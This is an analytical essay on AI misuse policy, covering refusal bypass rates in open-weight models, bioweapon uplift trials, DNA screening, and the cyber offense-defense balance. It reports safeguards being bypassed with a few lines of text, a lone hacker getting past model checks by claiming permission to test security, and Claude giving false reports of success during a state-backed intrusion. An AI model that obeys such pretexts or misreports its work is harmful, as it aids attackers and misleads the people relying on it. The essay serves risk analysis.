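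Rescorla illustrates how hard such monitoring is with a case from Anthropic, which reported that Moonshot had tried to copy Claude through illicit distillation, using more than 3 million requests. OpenAI was handling over 2 billion requests a day in 2025, and 3 million is about 0.15% of one day's traffic at that scale. Anthropic found the pattern anyway, but Rescorla doubts that companies can catch all such traffic, particularly when the people behind it try to hide. A small group planning one attack would also send far fewer requests than a company copying a model, so companies would have to detect it from the content of its requests.

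### How well refusals hold

Most of the evidence suggests that refusals in open-weight models work poorly. In 2026, the US government's AI testing centre worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing startup Moonshot. NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software or carry out offensive operations. K3 was limited by its skill. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

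Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refuses much more often. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards. The safeguards therefore stop almost all direct requests, but someone who knows how to bypass them can get nearly everything, and that knowledge can spread much faster than skill in chemistry or hacking.

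This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted when they wrote that alignment creates friction for casual attackers. But how much that friction helps depends on how many attackers are casual, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there is very little research on how attackers use AI.

Hosted models have more protection because their owners can put separate filters on inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Rescorla judges these measures "modestly effective" and expects the contest between attackers and defenders to continue. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the filters, and modified versions that no longer refuse are already widely available. Rescorla therefore thinks a hosted model's safeguards can at most push a sophisticated attacker towards an open model, which is somewhat less capable and has to run on the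 attacker's own hardware. That is a real disadvantage for the attacker, though it shrinks as open models improve.

Rescorla agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that policy has to focus on the downstream effects of misuse, but shows where this will be difficult. Much of the harmful content that AI generates cannot be reliably detected. And once someone has made a sexual image of a real person without consent, it may be too late to prevent the harm, because making and sharing the image is the harm. The fourth step of the argument fails here, because poor defences at the model level do not imply that downstream defences are better.

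### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Refusal training leaves a dangerous skill in the model and is meant to stop people from using it. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the skill. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the results.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model through practice on tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes practice across hundreds of domains at once. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model steadily getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during this training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. In AsiaOne's *Moonshot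 curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company says it aimed to avoid open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

Moonshot then compared versions on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
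| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this effect was small compared with the gain from post-training. Without the removal, post-training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker who downloaded the released model in November got a model far better at breaking into software than the one Moonshot had offered before.

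The likely reason is that hacking skill comes largely from coding skill. A programmer who understands a piece of software well enough to repair it already knows most of what is needed to break it, and Moonshot wanted to sell a model that is good at repairs. This gives some support to both sides of the exchange with Thompson. A dangerous ability grew out of general training, as Thompson feared, and for the same reason its developer could not remove much of it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, since a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing any virology.

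Another limit is that DeepSeek's open model already did better on the test than K3.1 Pro, so attackers lost little from Moonshot's restraint. Without that restraint, though, the best score in the table for an open model would have been about five points higher. Moonshot therefore kept its promise, which was only to avoid moving the frontier.

Narayanan and Kapoor list the removal of dual-use capabilities from models among the nonproliferation measures that they think reduce resilience, because defenders need those capabilities too. They have a point here, since any capability Moonshot took away from attackers is also unavailable to anyone who wants to use the model to check old software for flaws. Moonshot itself argues that open models are valuable for that work. But no government ordered the removal, and it restricted nobody else. It was a nonproliferation measure but not an extraordinary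 one, so Kapoor and Narayanan's objections about liberty and escalating state power don't apply to it.

### Defences that nobody has built yet

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the weakest part of their position in their May 2026 reply, where they call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They found no concrete federal action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research. They think the reason is political. To build resilience, legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and small firms have to use the help they get. A restriction on AI companies needs only the president's signature, and it puts the burden on the businesses that created the risk. They conclude that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking.

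This may be good advice for the future, but the present risk depends on the defences that exist now. Rescorla judges that attackers currently have the advantage in cybersecurity and may keep it for some time. If the downstream defences are missing, a claim about where defences should be gives no reason to think that misuse is under control.

Weak downstream defences also make even mediocre model-level safeguards more valuable. Suppose that a bank's own security stops 90% of attacks and a school's stops 20%. Out of 100 attacks on each, 10 succeed against the bank and 80 against the school. If refusals and monitoring stop half of all attacks beforehand, those numbers fall to 5 and 40, so the same safeguards prevent eight times as many successful attacks at the school. This hypothetical example assumes that model-level safeguards stop skilled and unskilled attackers equally often. The attackers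 who get past a refusal are probably the more skilled ones, who also do more damage. This reduces the benefit of the safeguards, especially against the worst attacks, but does not eliminate it.

Model-level measures can also provide delay. Kapoor and Narayanan think that nonproliferation can delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most, and they accept that testing before release could shift the balance toward defenders by giving them time to prepare. Moonshot works on a similar timescale. According to Maier, the company says that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. The value of three months depends on the defender. A software company can often fix a flaw in that time if someone tells it where to look. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff will be about as exposed after three months as before, unless somebody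 uses the time to help it.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that restrictions will take attention away from building resilience, and that the damage will be greater when the restrictions fail. That could happen, but the United States had placed few restrictions on what AI companies could release, and by their own account it still hadn't built much resilience, so it is hard to blame restrictions for the neglect.

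In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) take a middle position. They want developers to release weights in tiers, with more openness for models that have passed a serious risk assessment, and they want governments to invest in preparedness at the same time. Their strongest reason is that a developer who delays a release can still publish the weights later, but can't take them back once they are out. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask policymakers to prefer measures that do little harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, and a short delay seems to meet that standard better than an immediate release.

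Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Once that has happened, holding back a similar model mostly deprives defenders of it. Delaying release is therefore most useful for a model that is clearly ahead of everything already available, and only while it stays ahead.

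## What AI adds to an attacker's means: the case of biological weapons

Holding back a model protects people only if the model would give attackers something they don't already have. That is especially hard to judge for biological weapons, because attacks are rare. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, signed an open letter warning about biological weapons made with AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when its journalists privately ask AI leaders what worries them most, almost all name a killer pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the danger is real but doubt that AI adds much to it.

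### Marginal risk

Both of them helped write *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which set out the usual way to frame this question. The paper defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. More generally, the marginal risk of any model is R₁ − R₀, where R₀ is the risk when attackers have some baseline set of tools and R₁ is the risk when they also have the model. A model that gives out alarming information can have a marginal risk near zero if the same information is in any good library.

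To estimate marginal risk, an analyst names the attacker and the method of attack, then describes the risk and the defences that existed before the model. The analyst then shows what the model adds, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these six steps and found that only one covered them all. The study on biological weapons made its threat clear (untrained people creating a pandemic virus) but did not compare the model's help with what those people could find online. Kapoor and colleagues thought this omission kept the study from showing any added risk, though it did not make the study wrong.

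The same paper did find a considerable marginal risk when it applied the framework to fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people with no skill make images that once took practice with Photoshop.

### The comparison with the internet

Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to biological weapons in their 2025 essay. They expect terrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do, but think bioterror is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. (LeCun makes a similar comparison with search engines.) Information about biological weapons is already widely available online, and attackers still need dangerous materials, equipment and hands-on skill. If governments restrict access to the materials and equipment, that will also work against an attacker who has a chatbot.

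The research available at the time mostly supported the skeptics. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the relevant information, and added that obtaining information might not be a major barrier. Peppin and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the literature, which they found immature and often speculative, and saw no sign of an immediate risk from the models of that time.

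History also suggests that most potential attackers are held back by something other than a lack of knowledge. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological sciences every year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The article also gives a counterexample. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and it might have killed hundreds if it had known how to spread the gas properly. The cult had the chemists and the materials but planned the attack badly, and a chatbot might help with planning.

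The comparison with the internet also doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk. The internet may have made bioterrorism more likely, and AI could add more than the internet did. A search engine returns a list of pages that the reader must sort through for relevance, while a language model answers the reader's specific question and then follow-up questions. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told Transformer that this is "a pretty stark qualitative difference".

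### How the steps multiply

A calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an attacker has to get the right information, acquire the materials and then produce the weapon. The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the chance of completing a step once the earlier steps are done, so the chance of success is their product.

| Invented case | Information | Acquisition | Production | Success |
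|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| AI helps with information | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| AI helps with production too | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| The same, with better screening of orders | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.006 |

Without AI, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. AI help with information raises this to 4 in 1,000, and help with production raises it further to 12 in 1,000. Better screening halves the chance of acquiring the materials, which lowers the success rate to 6 in 1,000, still six times the rate without AI. To cancel out AI's contribution, screening would have to cut the chance of acquiring the materials from 0.1 to about 0.008.

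Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, AI's effect on the total depends on the factor by which it improves each one, and a step that is already easy has little room to improve. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the information is easy to find, the first figure should be closer to 0.9 than to 0.2, and even perfect advice would raise the total by only about a ninth. The production figure of 0.05 could in principle rise twentyfold. The public availability of information therefore limits the marginal risk only if AI provides nothing but information.

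The table leaves out how many people try. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) built a more realistic model of lone attackers and very small groups who want to start an epidemic. It includes the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the outbreak would spread, and the number of deaths. In one scenario, AI coaches people in both laboratory work and attack planning. Righetti assumes that this would enable far more science graduates to make a virus and double the share of capable graduates who try. A tool that makes success look possible may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried.

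### The trial of 153 novices

Some of the best public evidence on the production step comes from an experiment at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without a teacher in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered at the time, and the filters that normally catch dangerous requests were off.

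The tasks simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains (P = 0.759).

The other results lean slightly in AI's favour. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 people. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the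 step. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

The trial is weaker evidence against uplift than its main result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On the main outcome, the data are compatible with the AI group having between a quarter and 2.6 times the internet group's success rate. If the internet group's rate is 6.6%, the top of that range is about 17%, a rise of almost 11 percentage points. Righetti's scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a dangerous virus. The people and viruses in the trial differ from those in the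 scenario, so the comparison is rough, but the trial cannot quite rule out an effect of that size.

On the other hand, the trial was easier than a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. Even so, about 94% of them failed to complete the core tasks.

### Studies that found uplift

Researchers have found much larger effects on biology problems solved on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with language models also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

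That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The study was also small, with ten people from outside the sciences and 47 with a science or technical background. But it may understate what the models could do, since the models alone often beat the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

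In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of its tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, a result that the institute tested in a real laboratory. The institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. That second finding alone is weak evidence of marginal risk, because novices sometimes succeed without AI too, as when more than half of Hong and colleagues' internet group learned to grow cells.

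These studies are consistent with the trial because they tested answering questions and writing plans, which belong mostly to the information step, while the trial measured production. Together they suggest that 2025 models helped a lot with information but only a little with production, which would put the models near the second row of the table.

### Tacit knowledge and wrong advice

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which in a laboratory includes keeping samples free of contamination and noticing when cells look unhealthy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes skill rather than knowledge as often the main barrier for untrained people. Some of Hong and colleagues' observations fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language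 model, presumably because videos show how to do the work by hand. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had expected it to make growing cells difficult, yet this was much easier than they had thought. Far more people failed at assembling DNA, where they had to choose the right fragments and reagents and the models often gave wrong answers.

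Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice, so the novices' clumsiness was not the only problem. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. Both articles come from SecureBio, which has long warned about this danger, but the point about incorrect advice also appears in the original trial.

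Wrong advice from AI models protects the public against novices, because they can't recognise it. A trained biologist will often notice a bad suggestion and ask again, but a novice may spend a week following it. This protection depends on the models continuing to make mistakes. If a novice follows 20 pieces of advice and the model's mistakes are independent, raising its accuracy from 90% to 98% raises the chance that all 20 are right from about 12% to 67%. A fairly small gain in accuracy could therefore help a novice a great deal. It would help an expert less, because the expert would have caught most of the mistakes.

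### Newer models and better-trained users

The trial tested models that are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the accuracy of advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. In their illustration, the older model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and the newer one gets both right. Even with good advice, much can go wrong in making a virus, as the low completion rates in both groups show. But a skeptic can't use the trial as evidence that late-2026 models are harmless. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer systems have specialised biology tools.

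Studies of novices may also miss the people who would gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It adds that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In company tests described by Transformer, models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices by flattering them and leaving out details. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about beginners.

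A skeptic might reply that experts have less room to improve, but that depends on whether one measures improvement as a ratio or a difference. Suppose an invented expert has chances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 at the three steps, for an overall chance of 0.045. If AI raises the first to 1 and the last to 0.7, the overall chance becomes 0.07. The expert is then only about 1.6 times as likely to succeed, compared with 12 times for the novice in the table, but AI has added 0.025 to the expert's chance and only 0.011 to the novice's.

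Novices also deserve attention because there are far more of them. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology and about 20 million with science or engineering degrees. A small gain in ability across the larger group could produce more attackers than a large gain in the smaller one. A skeptic could better reply that very few people in either group want to start an epidemic.

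### Which baseline to use

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. The trial, which involved no laboratory work, tested whether Beam gave novices more help than Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 in planning how to make a dangerous virus. The company concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the sample was small and contained one significant outlier, so the trial does not rule out uplift.

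A larger problem would remain even with thousands of participants, because small increases in risk compound from one model to the next. Suppose that each of five new models makes an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the model before it. Each company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the attacker ends up about two and a half times as likely to succeed as before the first model (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5).

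*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uses a baseline that changes less over time. It defines material uplift as the increase in an attacker's capability over what other public research and tools allow, such as internet search, published papers and online forums. This better measures how much AI has changed the danger overall. For a company deciding whether to release one more model, however, a baseline that includes models already available is reasonable, because people could have used Kimi K3 even if Beam had stayed private. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines and ask analysts to state their assumptions. It is a mistake to treat the small uplift measured for a release decision as the total that AI has added.

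### Company thresholds

AI companies test for uplift because they have promised in their safety policies to strengthen safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. OpenAI watches for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and in December 2025 it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to do so. OpenAI's policy is meant to prevent severe harm, which Righetti says the company sets at $100 billion of damage.

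Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. According to Transformer, the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 with the safeguards for its lower level, but said it was not sure how uplift in tests translates to the real world. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold. Mowshowitz reported that in November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. He agreed, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

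These thresholds concern what a model can do. A test might show that a model has raised the information or production figure in the table, but not how many people would try or whether a supplier would stop them. Skeptics can therefore accept a company's test results and still think the resulting risk is small. The companies have chosen to add safeguards before anyone has shown a large effect in the laboratory, which is a defensible precaution when the alternative is to wait for an attack to prove the risk.

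### Screening DNA orders

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defence to be at the acquisition step. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each one with a database of dangerous sequences and checks what the customer wants the DNA for. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI can make this screening more accurate. A legitimate experiment in 2017 illustrates the danger. Scientists used DNA that cost about $100,000 to rebuild a pox virus that is harmless to people.

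In the United States, however, no rule required DNA screening when Transformer reviewed the law in early 2026. President Biden had ordered it for federally funded research, but President Trump replaced that order with one meant to cover other researchers too. The deadline passed without new rules, and two senators then introduced a bill. In September, Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) still described gaps in DNA screening. It discussed five cases Anthropic had found in which scientists, not novices, used Claude for risky biological research.

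AI might also help attackers get past DNA screening. In a test that Anthropic included in its evaluation of Opus 4.6, models could design DNA that worked or that escaped screening, but none could reliably design DNA that did both. That was reassuring in early 2026, but screening companies will have to keep improving if the models improve.

Biosecurity experts largely agree with the skeptics about where to put the defences. David Manheim, who runs a research association on long-term risks, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI, and Steph Batalis of Georgetown University agreed. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a report by the research institute RAND that sets out nine strategies and calls the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable if government, scientists, public health agencies and technology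 companies develop suitable safeguards. Manheim also suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious disease out of AI models' training data.

The weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is their assurance that defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against terrorists with AI. Even if a screening system continues to stop half of all attackers, more will get through if AI leads more people to try and more of them succeed at the other steps. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome it if fear of AI made governments spend more on preventing pandemics, but they consider it "highly counterproductive" to relabel old risks as AI risks and give priority to measures aimed at AI. That objection would be strong if such measures replaced screening, but it is weaker against a company that trains its model to refuse a few extremely dangerous requests, because this takes no resources away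 from screening.

### A small chance of a very large harm

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls biological attack the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI, because it doesn't require AI to act by itself. It also argues that even a low probability deserves attention when the harm would be enormous. For example, Righetti estimates that if AI coached attackers in laboratory work and planning, and nobody added new safeguards, the chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic would rise from about 0.15% to 1% a year. There would still be no such epidemic in 99 years out of 100, but expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

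These numbers are very uncertain, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of this kind as ungrounded. Righetti's 90% interval for the annual chance with AI's help runs from 0.15% to about 13%, so its lower end equals the best guess without AI. The estimate also assumes that AI has crossed the thresholds in the scenario, which no trial has clearly shown. But a skeptic who relies on this lack of trial evidence has to keep checking for new results, because the models change several times a year and a good laboratory trial takes months to plan and run.

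The same calculation supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Vaccines and early detection reduce deaths from an epidemic however the attacker learned to cause it, and they also help against natural outbreaks. In Righetti's model, the expected toll from lone attackers is about 2,000 deaths a year even without AI, which would by itself justify a law on DNA screening.

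## Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Skeptics are fairly calm about biological weapons because of barriers such as laboratory work and costly failures, but these barriers are mostly missing in attacks on computers. Their case on cybersecurity depends instead on AI helping defenders at least as much as attackers.

### What moves the offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance refers to which side gains more from a given capability, regardless of which side is already ahead. Skilled attackers can already get into most organisations they choose, so a new tool could help defenders more than attackers and still leave attackers ahead.

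Much of the debate is about software flaws, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something its owner never intended. When AI makes flaws easier to find, attackers and defenders both find more of them, but only the defenders then have slow work to do. The program's maker has to confirm the flaw, then write and publish a repair (a patch), and every owner has to install it. Some owners never do, perhaps because the maker has gone out of business or because nobody is willing to switch the machine off.

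Who gets the tool first also matters. Suppose defenders get a new model L months before attackers do, and need D months from that day to find a flaw and repair it on every machine. If attackers find the same flaw as soon as they have the model, they can exploit it for D − L months, or not at all if D is smaller than L. With a lead of five months, a browser that updates itself within two months is safe from this flaw, but a hospital scanner that takes two years to repair is open to attack for 19 months. For a machine that nobody will ever patch, a longer lead only postpones the danger. Publishing a patch can also increase the risk to owners who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

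Cybersecurity may have no single balance between attack and defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, then considers them under different assumptions about how good AI becomes and who has access to it.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor changed their view

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that giving defenders powerful AI tools "often improves the offense-defense balance in their favor." Defenders can search their own systems methodically and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. Their example was Google, which had added language models to its fuzzers. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge amounts of odd input and records what makes it crash.

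In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Kapoor and Narayanan added a historical argument in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that fuzzers and similar tools had been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and were free to download, yet society had coped. Defenders used the same tools, paid for much of their development, and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan asked why, given this history, language models should call for extraordinary measures.

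In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, and that 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They accepted that AI might upset it again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids "at real risk".

The comparison with fuzzers is helpful but incomplete, because a fuzzer only reports that a program crashed. A skilled person then has to work out whether the crash can be exploited and build a working attack from it, and few people can do this. According to CSIS, Mythos also did this work and combined several flaws into a single attack. The history of fuzzers is good evidence that defenders can cope when flaws become easy to find, but it offers little evidence about what happens when flaws also become easy to exploit.

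By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that better agents would upset the balance between attack and defence. Though not certain, they saw enough evidence that agents "might soon make widespread cyberoffense possible" to call for urgent action. They said they had underestimated this earlier because they underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI progress across domains. A forecaster who expects AI to improve gradually across the whole economy can be right on average and still miss a sudden improvement in one domain.

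They withdrew a judgment about speed, but not their claim that access to AI "often" helps defenders, and they still want to tilt the balance towards defenders. They had already granted in May that the balance could be upset, and in September they added only the timing and the urgency.

They still assess each danger separately, so a worse forecast for hacking does not commit them to a worse one for biological weapons or military AI. That is reasonable, but the mistake they admit to is not specific to hacking. If jaggedness hid a jump in one domain, it could hide one in another.

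### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, rather than putting it on general sale, so that they could repair important software first. This was an attempt to give defenders the kind of lead described above. Anthropic said it hoped to give them "a durable advantage", partly because the model's skills also help programmers write new software with fewer flaws.

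On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or over 200 a day since the project was announced. Finding flaws used to limit progress, but Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) had reported in March that three experienced security leaders thought AI was already finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

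Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, noted that almost none of the flaws found had been patched, complained that Anthropic would not release details, and said it was simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) bear partly on that last claim. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the earlier trend in hacking skill, so there does seem to have been a jump, but it was not unique to Mythos.

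After five months, the security company VulnCheck checked the public ledger in which Anthropic lists Glasswing's results. Anthropic claimed that 421 findings had been fixed in the original software, but VulnCheck could not reproduce that number from the lists. For example, one list contained 70 flaws with a standard public identifier, while the main list contained 82. VulnCheck still considers such AI tools very valuable for finding flaws. Glasswing therefore strongly suggests that flaws have become easier to find, but it is rather weak evidence that repairs have kept up.

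### How long a lead lasts

Defenders lose their lead when attackers get an equally good model that nobody can monitor or switch off, which in practice means an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It used 70 short tasks that each test one skill, and simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

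| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None (it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

The lag has narrowed since most of 2025, when it was six to ten months. Price also matters, at least to an attacker who plans to try many times. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at 28 cents.

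Lyptus Research found a similar lag in a separate study, which Clark describes in *Import AI 452*. The study measured a model's hacking skill by how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best closed models in the study reached a little over three hours, and among models released since 2024, the figure doubled every 5.7 months. The open model GLM-5 also trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months, so if both kept to the trend, GLM-5 would manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

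These results don't mean that open models can now do what Mythos Preview did in April. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would match it between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that it cannot predict from its measurements whether they will repeat such a large jump. The next leading open model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind those models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which makes them easier to attack than a well-guarded company's.

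Even so, the estimates agree well enough for planning. Defenders who get a new model first can expect a lead of months, not years.

### What attackers have done so far

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the first well-documented case of a largely automated hacking campaign. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded against a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude's output also included false reports of success, so the hackers needed to check it.

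A state-backed group probably had skilled hackers already, but a case from 2026 suggests what AI can do for someone without them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker was careless enough to edit a résumé on the same server that launched the attacks. The investigators were struck by how little the hacker contributed. Many of the instructions were vague, and Claude filled in the technical work and much of the plan.

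In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged only one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 only nine, because the hacker claimed to have permission to test security. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Uren concludes that only a person's intent separates this work from legitimate testing. But the case also shows that nothing stops the attack if the model can't tell the difference and the victims' own defences are poor.

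People chose the aim of both campaigns, but they differed greatly in skill. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and it questions the old assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication is a good guide to the danger. Investigators can no longer be sure that advanced techniques are the work of an advanced attacker.

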